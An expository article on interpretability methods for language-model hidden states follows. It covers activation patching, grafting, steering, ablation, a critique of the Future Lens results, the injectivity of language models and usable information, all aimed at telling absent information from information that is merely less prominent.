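# Why interventions on hidden states can miss information that is there, and how to tell absence from low prominence

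## Hidden states, activation patching and what a null result looks like

Activation patching is a method for finding out which parts of a language model's internal computation affect its output. A researcher runs the model on one text, saves some of the intermediate numbers it computes, copies them into the model's run on a second text, and measures whether the output changes. The method comes from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained models, and researchers have used it to study how models recall facts, copy names and do arithmetic. If the output changes, the copied numbers evidently carried something that affects it. If the output doesn't change, the numbers may still have contained the information the researcher was looking for.

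### From text to hidden states

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that revise them. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. Llama-3.3-70B, the model examined in *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026), has 80 layers and 8,192 numbers in each hidden state, so a ten-token prompt produces about 6.5 million numbers.

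Layers mostly add to what is there. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes the step from one layer to the next, in simplified form, as

$$h_{\ell+1}(t) = h_\ell(t) + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_\ell)_t + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h_\ell(t)),$$

where $h_\ell(t)$ is the hidden state of token $t$ at layer $\ell$. The attention term brings in information from other tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that works on each token separately. Since every layer adds its contribution to a running total, researchers speak of the residual stream: the succession of hidden states at one token, from the bottom of the stack to the top. Attention runs in one direction only. A token can draw on itself and on earlier tokens, never on later ones.

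After the last layer the model converts the hidden state into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. If $s_w$ is the logit of token $w$, the probability that $w$ comes next is

$$p(w) = \frac{e^{s_w}}{\sum_{v} e^{s_v}}.$$

The difference between two logits therefore equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, which makes logit differences a convenient measure. The model makes such a prediction at every token of the prompt. The prediction at the final token supplies the next token, and the model appends that token and runs again to generate more text.

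### Activation patching step by step

Lincroft and colleagues use two prompts that differ only in the landmark.

1. Run the model on the source prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and save its hidden states. The model answers "Paris".
2. Run it on the receiving prompt, "The Colosseum is in the city of", and record the output. The model answers "Rome".
3. Run it on the receiving prompt once more, but at one chosen token and layer overwrite the hidden state with the saved one. The later layers then continue from the altered state.
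4. Compare the output with that of the unaltered run.

In symbols, the replacement at layer $\ell^*$ and token $t^*$ is

$$h^{\text{receiving}}_{\ell^*}(t^*) \leftarrow h^{\text{source}}_{\ell^*}(t^*).$$

In Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, Lincroft and colleagues copied the layer-20 state at "Tower" onto the last fragment of "Colosseum", and the answer changed from "Rome" to "Paris". Other researchers use different names for the receiving prompt, including the destination, target, base and corrupted prompt. Researchers also patch less than a whole hidden state, such as the output of a single attention head or one neuron.

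A patch can reveal only what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in states from "The Louvre is in" tests for the landmark, while patching in states from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" tests for the language of the text. A hidden state may well encode that the text is in English, but the Louvre patch would not show it because both prompts are in English.

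What a patch tests also depends on the direction of copying. Copying a state from a run that shows some behaviour into a run that lacks it tests whether that state is enough to produce the behaviour. Copying the other way tests whether the behaviour depends on the state that the patch overwrites. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other.

To measure the effect, Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend the logit difference, here $m = s_{\text{Paris}} - s_{\text{Rome}}$, scaled by the gap between the two unaltered runs:

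$$\rho = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{receiving}}}{m_{\text{source}} - m_{\text{receiving}}}.$$

A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a score of 1 means full transfer, with "Paris" as far ahead of "Rome" as in the source run. The score falls below 0 if a patch pushes the model the wrong way, and rises above 1 if it overshoots.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that $m$ is 6 in the source run, −4 in the receiving run and −1 after the patch. The score is then 3/10, or 0.3, but the model still answers "Rome", so anyone who looked only at the answer would report no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda warn against all-or-nothing measures for this reason. They also have reservations about probabilities, because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Some null results occur only because the measure is too coarse, and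 they disappear with a finer one.

### Patching, grafting, steering and ablation

Researchers edit hidden states in four ways, one of which is copying them between two matched prompts. These edits fail for different reasons, so a null result from one does not imply a null result from the others.

Grafting copies a hidden state into a prompt that has nothing to do with the source. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, built a general framework for it. In one example they take the hidden state at "CEO" and write it over a question mark in a receiving prompt that otherwise consists of strings and their repetitions, a format that encourages the model to repeat whatever the question mark now stands for. In another, the receiving prompt is "The capital of X is" and the state of a country's name takes the place of X. The general form is

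$$h_{\ell^*}(t^*) \leftarrow f\big(h_\ell(t)\big),$$

where the layer, the token and even the model may differ between the two sides, and $f$ is an optional conversion that often does nothing at all. With the source text gone, anything specific to that text must have come through the copied state. Ghandeharioun and colleagues add a caution: the layers after the graft can contribute information of their own. A model that receives the state for "France" may produce "Paris" because its weights link the two, whether or not the state held the capital. Future Lens, an experiment on predicting later words from a single hidden state, is also a graft.

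Steering leaves the hidden state in place and adds a direction to it,

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v,$$

with $\alpha$ setting the strength and sign of the push. Jalal-Kamali gave Llama-3.3-70B requests with a mildly objectionable premise, such as drafting an unkind message, which the model sometimes carried out and sometimes met with a clarifying question. The direction $v$ was the average hidden state before clarifying questions minus the average before other responses, taken at layer 40 and scaled to length 1. On 50 test prompts the model asked for clarification 40% of the time without steering, 86% of the time at $\alpha = 12$ and never at $\alpha = -12$. These were large pushes: the median length of a hidden state at that layer was 12.1, so the addition was about as long as the state itself.

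Ablation removes a direction. With $v$ of length 1,

$$h \leftarrow h - (h \cdot v)\,v,$$

which leaves the hidden state with no component along $v$. (Many researchers also use the word for setting an activation to zero or to its average.) Jalal-Kamali removed the clarification direction at all 80 layers, and the number of clarifying questions fell from 21 in 50 to 9 in 50. After an exchange of the prompts used for finding the direction and those used for testing it, the fall was from 23 to 5.

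The control in that experiment gave an informative null result. Removing a random direction reduced the number of clarifying questions from 21 to 19 in one half of the experiment and left it at 23 in the other. Yet the wording changed in 42 of 50 responses in one half and 44 of 50 in the other. The edit affected the output but barely changed how often the model asked clarifying questions, so the null result can't be explained by an edit that did nothing.

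A probe, by contrast, is a small model that a researcher trains to predict some property from hidden states without editing them. Jalal-Kamali also trained a probe, took its success as evidence that the information was present, and then used steering and ablation to test whether that information drove the behaviour.

### When the output does not move

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) report a failed patch with all its numbers in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*. Their source prompts showed a model ten worked examples of a task, such as English words with their Spanish translations, followed by a new word. Their receiving prompts contained the same words with the answers shuffled, so that "dog" might stand next to "gato". The task was translation for a Llama model and changing present-tense verbs to the past tense for a Qwen model. They made every edit at the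 last token of the receiving prompt and averaged over 64 prompts for each model.

| Edit | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Source state copied at one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Source states copied at that layer and all later ones | 1 (by definition) | 1 (by definition) |
| Steering vector at full size | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Steering vector at the size of the natural difference | 0.007 | 0.017 |

The scores are fractions of the gain from copying at all the later layers. In Qwen that gain was 4.41 on the logarithmic scale, which multiplies the odds of the right answer over the alternative by about 82. The one-layer patch multiplied them by about 1.06. Strictly, a null result is one that researchers cannot distinguish from its control. Llama's score qualifies, with a 95% interval from −0.041 to 0.005. Qwen's interval, from 0.005 to 0.023, narrowly excludes zero, so the patch had a real effect there,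 though one small enough that most people would treat it as zero.

Despite these results, the hidden state at the chosen layer may still have held information about the task. The shuffled examples were still in the receiving prompt, and the later layers could go on drawing on them. The success of the all-layer patch doesn't show where the information was either. That patch includes the final layer at the final token, from which the model computes its answer directly, so it would have worked whatever the earlier state contained.

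The steering result shows that the later layers respond to some edits at this site. But the full-size steering vectors were 77 times (Qwen) and 26 times (Llama) as long as the median natural difference between the two runs, so their success does not show that the natural state carried the task. Shih and colleagues claim little from the failed patch because it tests only one site, and the model may represent the task elsewhere, spread it over several states or construct it in later layers.

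The inference that they avoid has a simple form:

1. If the hidden state contained the information, copying it would change the output.
2. The output did not change.
3. Therefore the hidden state does not contain the information.

The argument is valid, so whether it is sound depends on the claim that a copied state will change the output if it contains the information. Lincroft and colleagues, for example, rely on this claim when they introduce the technique behind a browser tool that lets non-experts run their own patches. They describe the Eiffel Tower test and write of the output that "if it is unchanged, the relevant information was encoded elsewhere".

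They are more careful elsewhere. They limit what a patch can establish to one site and one pair of prompts, and they note that a patch with no effect guides how a researcher revises the experiment. They also distinguish what a model represents from what it uses, and they say patching studies use. By that distinction, an unchanged output is at most evidence that the model did not use the state for this answer, so their sentence about encoding goes further than the method supports.

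Zhao holds that a failed patch does not prove a variable irrelevant to the behaviour. If Zhao is right, a failed patch does not prove the variable absent from the hidden state either. A model cannot use what a state does not contain, so proof of absence would also be proof of irrelevance.

An output may stay unchanged for at least four other reasons. The signal may be present but too weak for the later layers to respond to, even if a trained probe could detect it, and what counts as "present" depends partly on how the information is extracted. The edit may target the wrong layer or token, use the wrong direction, or copy a state into a context that does not suit it. Other components may compensate for the edit. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which backup components restored about 70% of the effect that an ablation had removed. Finally, the hidden state may contain the information without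 the model using it for the output being measured.

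## A first case: predicting later words from one hidden state

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested whether the last hidden state of a prompt carries information about tokens beyond the next one. Training rewards a language model for predicting the next token, so one might expect the state to carry little about later ones. The team used GPT-J-6B, an open model with six billion parameters, 28 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. One of their methods, a graft, mostly failed. They suspected that the information was in the hidden state anyway, and they built a more sensitive method to look for it.

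Pal and colleagues use the prompt "Madison Square Garden is located in" as their running example. GPT-J continues it with "New York City", so by the last layer the state at "in" must favour "New". They ask whether a single state at "in" also encodes "York" and "City". They write $N=0$ for the next token, $N=1$ for the one after it, and so on, up to $N=3$.

Their texts came from the Pile, GPT-J's training dataset. They trained linear models on 100,000 tokens, each with the text before it, trained prompts on 10,000 of those tokens, and tested on another 1,000. They kept only places where GPT-J predicted the next token correctly. A method's top prediction counted as correct when it matched GPT-J's own prediction at that place with the whole text available.

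### Linear models and grafts

Two of the methods do without GPT-J's later layers. One linear model converts the hidden state directly into a logit for each of the 50,400 tokens in the vocabulary. The other estimates a hidden state further along in the text,

$$f_\theta\big(h_\ell(T)\big) \approx h_L(T+N),$$

where $T$ is the last token of the prompt, $\ell$ the layer of the hidden state and $L$ the final layer. To find "York", this model takes the state at "in" and estimates the final-layer state at "New", from which GPT-J would predict "York". GPT-J's own output step then turns the estimate into logits. Pal and colleagues trained a separate model for every layer and every value of $N$.

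The graft replaces the hidden state at the last token of an unrelated receiving prompt with the state at "in" from the same layer. Pal and colleagues wrote four generic receiving prompts, including "Hello! Could you please tell me more about" and "The concepts in this hidden state listed are". Each prompt ends in an opening quotation mark or bracket, and none contains any clue to New York.

For the last method they replaced the words of the receiving prompt with ten trainable vectors of 4,096 numbers each, which enter the model where the vectors for ordinary tokens would. They kept GPT-J's weights frozen and adjusted only these vectors $c$, so as to minimise

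$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\hat y_{M+N};\, y_{T+N}\big).$$

Here $y_{T+N}$ is GPT-J's probability distribution over tokens in the source run, and $\hat y_{M+N}$ is its distribution in the receiving run, whose prompt is $M=10$ tokens long. The KL divergence measures how far apart two distributions are and equals zero when they are the same. Training thus searches for a context that makes the receiving run's distribution match the source run's. Pal and colleagues trained one such prompt per layer, for $N=1$, and reused it for the other distances.

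The learned prompt does not correspond to any readable instruction. Pal recalls in the podcast interview *Opening AI's Black Box*, from The Cognitive Revolution, that translating the vectors back into tokens produced gibberish. The prompt is also small. It has 40,960 numbers, compared with about 17 million in the linear model that estimates a hidden state and about 206 million in the one that maps directly to the vocabulary. David Bau, a co-author, argues there that training on so little data could not have taught the model all these phrases, so the prompt must be bringing out knowledge that GPT-J already had.

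### What each method recovered

The learned prompt matched GPT-J's later predictions more than 48% of the time at its best layers. For comparison, Pal and colleagues counted pairs of neighbouring tokens in 900,000 Pile documents and guessed each token from the one before it. This bigram baseline was right 20.1% of the time at $N=1$.

The learned prompt did best at layer 14, halfway through the model's layers. The table shows accuracy at that layer for $N=1$, sorted by the source prompt's last token, whose state the graft copies.

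| Last token of source prompt | Test cases | Linear, to vocabulary | Linear, to hidden state | Fixed prompt | Learned prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four or more characters | 422 | 23.9% | 24.4% | 18.0% | 52.1% |
| Fewer than four characters | 578 | 26.5% | 24.9% | 21.8% | 46.9% |
| Numerical | 24 | 12.5% | 16.7% | 20.8% | 33.3% |
| Uppercase, no space before it | 24 | 29.2% | 26.3% | 0.0% | 23.3% |

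Pal and colleagues write that the learned prompt beats the linear models for every type of token, but their table contradicts this for uppercase tokens without a preceding space. The exception matters little because the row covers only 24 cases, so the gap between 29.2% and 23.3% is one or two tokens. The row may also contain an error, since neither 26.3% nor 23.3% corresponds to a whole number of cases out of 24.

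For the longer tokens (422 cases), the fixed prompt scored 18.0%, below the bigram baseline, while the learned prompt scored 52.1% on the same hidden states. Someone who had run only the fixed-prompt experiment might have concluded that the hidden states held no information about the token after next.

Pal and colleagues had allowed for this outcome. They say that if the fixed prompt makes the model produce the later tokens, the state encodes them prominently. If it does not, the state may still encode them, but the information "may just be less prominent". They take the learned prompt's success as confirmation of this. On the web page for *Anticipating Subsequent Tokens from a Single Hidden State* (2023), Pal, Sun and colleagues call information about the distant future "very common" in hidden states.

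Bau suggests that after "Marty McFly from", the state may not spell out "Back to the Future" but hold something like a pointer, which GPT-J's weights can look up and expand into the phrase. A linear model has no access to those weights, and a fixed prompt may fail to trigger the lookup. Bau adds that fixed prompts may also fail because inserting a state from another run may disrupt the run that receives it.

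### The tokens already in the receiving run

To predict "City" in the receiving run, the model needs something in the two positions after the graft. Pal and colleagues fill them with the tokens from the source run. Their equation for the receiving run, in the notation used here, is

$$\hat y_{M+N} = G\big([c_1,\dots,c_M,\,x_{T+1},\dots,x_{T+N}]\big) \quad\text{with}\quad h_\ell(M) \leftarrow h_\ell(T),$$

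where $G$ is GPT-J and $x_{T+1},\dots,x_{T+N}$ are the tokens that followed the source prompt. So when the model has to produce "York", the word "New" is already in front of it. When it has to produce "City", it has "New York". The equations for the fixed prompts and the learned prompt agree on this. The linear models get the hidden state and nothing else.

Pal confirms the practice, at least for $N=2$ and $N=3$, in the interview with The Cognitive Revolution. The host, Nathan Labenz, had noticed that the fixed prompt did better at longer distances, which is odd if the guesses come from the copied state. Pal suggests that the extra token gave the model a direction. At $N=3$ the best fixed prompt reached 36.5%, while the linear models fell to about 15%. The learned prompt reached 46.9%, so its lead over the best fixed prompt had shrunk to about 10 percentage points.

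This makes the comparison between the learned prompt and the linear models unfair. The next table shows what each method could use at $N=1$. The figures for the linear models and grafts are averages over all 1,000 test cases at layer 14, computed from the scores for short and long tokens.

| Method | Has the hidden state at "in" | Has the token "New" | Accuracy for "York" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigram counts | no | yes | 20.1% |
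| Linear models | yes | no | about 25% |
| Fixed prompt | yes | yes | about 20% |
| Learned prompt | yes | yes | about 49% |

The learned prompt scores about 24 points higher than the linear models, and the supplied token alone gives about 20 points. The two sources of information overlap, so one cannot simply add their scores, but the token could plausibly account for most of the lead. The lead is therefore weak evidence that GPT-J's own layers are needed to decode the hidden state. A fairer test would have given the linear models the token "New" as well.

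The supplied token can't explain the whole 49%, though. If the copied state contributed nothing, the model would have to guess "York" from "New" and a prompt that is the same in every test. Its best strategy would be to always choose the most frequent next token, as given by good bigram counts, and its accuracy could not be much above 20%.

The ceiling is approximate. Pal and colleagues counted bigrams in ordinary text but tested at places where GPT-J had just made a correct prediction, which are probably easier than average. The learned prompt could adapt to these places, unlike the bigram counts. Still, this difference seems unlikely to account for the result, because it would have to more than double the baseline.

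So the state at "in" most likely helps the model predict "York", and the fixed prompts failed to bring this out. At $N=1$, it seems reasonable to infer from a failed graft that the signal is less prominent. At $N=2$ and $N=3$ there is no baseline for comparison, because, as Pal says in the interview, the counts of three- and four-token sequences were too large to compute. A baseline built from those counts would presumably score well above 20%, since it could use two or three true tokens.

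The state may also contribute something less specific than the word "York". Suppose a text about the technology industry continues with "San Francisco", and the hidden state before "San" encodes only that the text is about technology. A linear model given only that state would have to choose among thousands of possible words. A model that also has "San" can use the topic to pick "Francisco" over "Diego". The learned prompt would then predict "Francisco" correctly even though the state did not encode that word, because the experiment measures what the state adds to the tokens already supplied.

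*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) describes the same hazard in training. A model that always receives the correct earlier tokens can learn a shortcut for predicting the next one from them, and may never learn to derive it from the original prompt. The paper names this shortcut after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language.

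### What shuffled states would have shown

Training the prompt again on shuffled states would separate the two sources directly. Each receiving run keeps its true tokens but gets a hidden state from some other text. That state carries no information about the right answer, so any accuracy the new prompt reaches must come from the supplied tokens and the prompt itself. Subtracting that accuracy from the original score gives the state's contribution. Pal and colleagues do not report running this test. Researchers who train probes have a related safeguard, the control task.

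If the bigram argument is right, a prompt trained on shuffled states should score somewhat over 20% at $N=1$. A score near 49% would mean that the hidden state had contributed nothing and that the argument was wrong. The outcome at $N=3$ is much harder to guess, because the fixed prompt's 36.5% may have come largely from the three supplied tokens. If so, a prompt trained on shuffled states might score close to 46.9%.

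A new prompt is trained on the shuffled states so that it can learn to ignore them. The existing prompt has learned to rely on the graft, so if the states were swapped only at test time, a state from a text about cooking could push the model away from "York". Accuracy might then fall below what the supplied token alone would allow, making the state's contribution look larger than it was.

The study already contains something close to this control. The grafted state can affect the prediction of "York" only through attention from the token "New" in the layers above the graft. A graft at the output of layer 28 has no layers above it, so it cannot affect that prediction. Pal and colleagues also trained a prompt for this layer. Its score at $N=1$ therefore depends only on the prompt and the supplied token, though they do not discuss it as a baseline.

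They report that information about later tokens peaks in the middle layers, and Bau reads the decline after the peak as a sign that GPT-J erases the information to make room for other things. But a graft at a later layer leaves fewer layers in which subsequent tokens can use the information, so accuracy would fall even if the information were still there. The linear models do not depend on the remaining layers. According to Labenz's description of the graph, their accuracy was roughly flat across the layers and rose slightly, which is evidence against erasure.

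### Later work on other models

Pal and colleagues tested only GPT-J, which they list as a limitation. Others have since fitted linear maps to newer models, and the results depend heavily on the text. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained linear probes on Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models continuing passages from the Pile. Accuracy fell steadily as the probes predicted further ahead, and at eight tokens they did no better than guessing from overall token frequencies. But when the models completed rhyming couplets, probes at the end of the first line predicted the rhyme word far better, although it was also about eight tokens away on average.

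English articles provide an even clearer case, because a model has to anticipate the following word to choose between "a" and "an". *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (Kim and Lee, 2026) refits the linear map from Future Lens on Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-3-1B. From the hidden state before the article, the map placed the word after the article among its top five predictions about 90% of the time in the best layers, far more often than for randomly chosen positions. Top-five accuracy is a more lenient measure than Pal and colleagues' main one, and Kim and Lee kept only cases in which the model predicted both the article and the following word correctly. But the map's input does not include the article, so supplied tokens cannot explain the result. The result also shows that a linear map can recover a later word well when the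 model's next prediction depends on that word.

Experiments on artificial tasks also suggest that how far ahead a model carries information depends on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), models trained on strings from a formal grammar carried information mainly about the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths through a graph also carried a comparatively large amount about later steps. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from the literature.

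A hidden state can predict later tokens even if the model doesn't plan ahead. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two possible reasons for this kind of prediction. The model may compute features for later use that don't help with the current token, which they call pre-caching. Or the features that help with the current token may happen to help with later ones, which they call breadcrumbs. To tell these apart, they trained models in a way that prevented errors at later tokens from shaping the computation at earlier ones. Models the size of GPT-2 performed almost as well when trained this way, which favours breadcrumbs, but the gap grew with scale and was no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters.

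Evidence from a newer model also favours breadcrumbs. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) fitted linear maps to Gemma 2 that predicted up to five tokens further ahead. The maps relied more on features that served the immediate prediction than on pre-cached features.

The survey *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025) overstates Future Lens's results when it cites the linear probes as "proving that transformers implicitly build multi-step plans". Those probes were the study's weaker methods, scoring about five points above the bigram baseline at $N=1$ and only about 15% at $N=3$. Even the learned prompt's score would not establish a plan, since breadcrumbs could also produce it.

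None of these later studies trains a learned prompt again, with or without shuffled states. The nearest successor to the grafting half of *Future Lens* is *ParaScopes* (Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues, 2025). *ParaScopes* copied the states of every layer of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct at a paragraph break into an almost blank prompt, then let the model write up to 128 tokens without the original text. It measured how similar the result was to the paragraph that had actually followed. On the same scale, a fresh continuation from the full text scored 0.82.

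The grafted runs scored 0.43, while a run from the blank prompt without a graft scored 0.20, so the copied states carried information about the coming paragraph. Pochinkov and colleagues also ran the blank prompt with the first few true tokens of the paragraph and no graft, which shows how much those tokens help on their own. Five tokens raised the score to 0.50, higher than with the graft.

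## What it means for information to be encoded, absent or less prominent

Pal and colleagues found that their fixed prompts failed to bring out later words, and suggested that the words were still in the hidden state but less prominent. Testing this requires a definition of absence. On the simplest definition, a piece of information is absent from a state if no method could recover it from that state. By that standard hidden states lack very little, because the last state of a prompt almost always determines the entire prompt.

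### Different prompts give different states

A function is injective if it never gives the same output for two different inputs. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that language models have this property. The input is a prompt $s$, and the output $r(s;\theta)$ is the last token's hidden state at the final layer of a model with weights $\theta$. Draw the initial weights at random from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, and train for any finite number $T$ of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Then, with probability one,

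$$s \neq s' \;\Rightarrow\; r(s;\theta_T) \neq r(s';\theta_T)$$

for all prompts up to the model's maximum length.

This may seem surprising, since some parts of a model do merge inputs. Layer normalisation, for instance, largely discards the average and the scale of a vector's entries. But there are only finitely many prompts, and they land in a space with thousands of dimensions, so two of them could meet only by coincidence. The proof makes that precise:

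1. Take two different prompts and treat the squared distance between their states as a function of the weights, $g(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta)\rVert^2$. Every component of the model is real-analytic, meaning that a convergent power series describes it near any point, so $g$ is real-analytic too.
2. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, in the way that a curve in a plane has no area.
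3. One setting of the weights with $g(\theta) > 0$ is enough to exclude the first possibility. If the prompts differ in length or in their last token, switch off everything except the embeddings, which already differ. If they first differ earlier, make one attention head look almost entirely at that position and copy what is there.
4. Random initial weights therefore have probability zero of making the two prompts collide. As the number of pairs is finite, the same holds for all pairs at once.
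5. A gradient step can stretch and bend the space of weights, but outside a negligible set it can't flatten a region that has volume into one that has none. Training therefore never moves the weights onto a collision, except with probability zero.

The assumptions exclude some real models. The activation functions must be analytic, which allows GELU and tanh but excludes ReLU because it has a kink at zero. The arithmetic must be exact, which rules out quantisation (storing numbers with only a few bits). Anyone can also deliberately create a collision by giving two tokens the same embedding. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (Von Strauss, 2025) adds that the proof does not cover clipping or low-precision updates during training. Developers commonly use both, so the theorem describes an idealised version of most deployed models.

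Von Strauss also extends the result to every layer. At a given layer, either some pair of prompts collides whatever the weights are, or collisions occur only on a set of weights with zero volume. Collisions are unavoidable in the vector that enters the first layer, because it depends only on the last token and its position. Two prompts of equal length that end in the same token therefore start from identical vectors, and information about the earlier tokens is absent. The construction in step 3 shows that a single attention layer is enough to change this.

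Nikolaou and colleagues then searched for collisions in trained models, counting any two last-token states less than $10^{-6}$ apart as a collision. They compared the states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions. The table gives the smallest distance between any two prompts.

| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
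| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |

In a harder test, Nikolaou and colleagues took the ten prompts with the closest states and appended every token in the vocabulary to each. This gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, and again none collided. Von Strauss also found no collisions in Llama 3 and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters, even after rounding the hidden states to 8 bits. After rounding to 4 bits, 1,713 pairs of prompts had identical states in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues had found no collisions in models reduced to 4 bits, but they rounded the weights instead of the hidden states, and a model with coarse weights can still produce finely graded states.

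Two states may be distinct and still too close to tell apart in practice. In *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) compared a sequence with the same sequence after one more repetition of its last token. They proved that the two final states come arbitrarily close as the sequence grows, provided that information about position fades with distance. At the 16-bit precision at which models often run, the states eventually become identical, so the model cannot respond to the two sequences differently. Nikolaou and colleagues did not see this convergence with ordinary text in GPT-2 Small, where the smallest distances between states grew with prompt length and then leveled off.

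According to Von Strauss, if the two closest states lie a distance $m$ apart, any disturbance smaller than $m/2$ leaves all states distinct, while a larger one can merge two of them. How well information survives in practice therefore depends on how far apart the states are relative to the noise.

### Why "encoded" needs a reader

If different prompts always give different states, some function recovers the prompt from the state. The state therefore determines every property of the prompt, such as its language, its topic or the number of commas in it. It also determines the model's greedy continuation, the text the model produces if it always picks the highest-scoring token, because that text depends only on the prompt and the fixed weights. So GPT-J's state at the final "in" of "Madison Square Garden is located in" determines the continuation "New York City" and everything GPT-J would write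 after it.

Under this notion of information, the question behind *Future Lens* could already be settled from theory, without any experiment. But that answer is almost useless, because the theorem also holds at random initialisation. The state of an untrained model determines "New York City" just as well. To get the words out of that state, one would have to reconstruct the prompt and run the trained GPT-J on it, so all the knowledge about New York would come from the decoding procedure.

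Nikolaou and colleagues argue that when a probe or an attempt at inversion fails, missing information is never the reason. They are right about properties that the prompt determines, as long as the whole last-token state is used. But the state at an early token can't hold later parts of the prompt beyond what the earlier text makes predictable, because attention can't reach later tokens. No state can hold the outcome of a random draw that the model has yet to make. The theorem also covers only whole states, whereas researchers often patch the output of one attention head or the component along one direction, and these may lack the information entirely.

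Recovering the prompt takes considerable effort even when the hidden states determine it. SipIt, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues, needs the states of all tokens at one layer. It works from left to right, trying candidates for each token until one reproduces the observed state, and it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small without error. Recovery from the last token's state alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method to future work.

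Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, show that a method can fail to recover information that is there. They ran a gradient-based search on GPT-2's last-layer states, again using all positions, and recovered 66.9% of 450 ten-token prompts exactly. When they doubled the number of search steps and raised the limit on candidate tokens from 2,000 to 10,000, they recovered 97.5% of 200 prompts exactly. The hidden states were equally informative both times, so the gain of about 30 points came from the search.

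It therefore makes sense to ask what a particular reader can recover from a hidden state. A reader is anything that extracts information from that state, such as a trained probe or the model's later layers.

### Usable information

Standard information theory has no place for the reader. The mutual information between a hidden state $h$ and a property $Y$ is

$$I(h;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid h),$$

where the entropy $H(Y)$ measures uncertainty about $Y$ in bits, and $H(Y \mid h)$ is the uncertainty that remains for an ideal observer of the state. A balanced yes-or-no property has an entropy of 1 bit. If the prompt determines $Y$ and the state determines the prompt, no uncertainty remains, and the mutual information is 1 bit in trained and untrained models alike.

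Mutual information also obeys the data-processing inequality,

$$I(t(h);Y) \le I(h;Y),$$

for any function $t$. Computation on a state can lose information about $Y$ but never add any. This suits the study of communication channels. It is less helpful for a neural network, whose layers exist to turn an awkward form of the input into a convenient one.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replaced the ideal observer with a limited one. They choose a set $\mathcal V$ of permitted predictors, for example all linear classifiers. A predictor $f$ outputs a probability distribution over the values of $Y$, written $f[h]$ if it sees the state and $f[\varnothing]$ if it does not. They then define

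$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid h) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb E\big[-\log f[h](Y)\big], \qquad H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid \varnothing) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb E\big[-\log f[\varnothing](Y)\big],$$

$$I_{\mathcal V}(h \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid h).$$

The last quantity, the $\mathcal V$-information or usable information, measures how much the state improves the best prediction that any member of $\mathcal V$ can make. It is zero if $h$ and $Y$ are independent, and it is never negative because Xu and colleagues require that predictors be able to ignore the state. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information.

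Processing can increase usable information, so usable information does not obey the data-processing inequality. Xu and colleagues give the example of messages encrypted with RSA. With unlimited computation, the encrypted text reveals as much as the plain text, but a practical language classifier gets almost nothing from it until someone decrypts it.

Suppose a state has two coordinates, $a$ and $b$, each independently $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and $Y$ is whether their signs match. The mutual information between the state and $Y$ is 1 bit. Usable information depends on the probabilities a classifier assigns, and a linear classifier does best here by always assigning 50%, so the usable information for linear classifiers is 0. This is true even though a straight boundary can sort three of the four sign combinations correctly. If a later layer computes the product $ab$ and stores it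 in a third coordinate, linear classifiers can use the full bit.

This leads to workable definitions. A property is encoded in a hidden state, relative to a class of readers $\mathcal V$ and a bound $\varepsilon$, if $I_{\mathcal V}(h \to Y) > \varepsilon$. It is absent, relative to the same class and bound, if $I_{\mathcal V}(h \to Y) \le \varepsilon$. The bound is necessary because no finite experiment can show that a quantity is exactly zero. The same property can be absent for linear readers and encoded for a small neural network. (Trained probes give estimates of these quantities, with errors of their own.)

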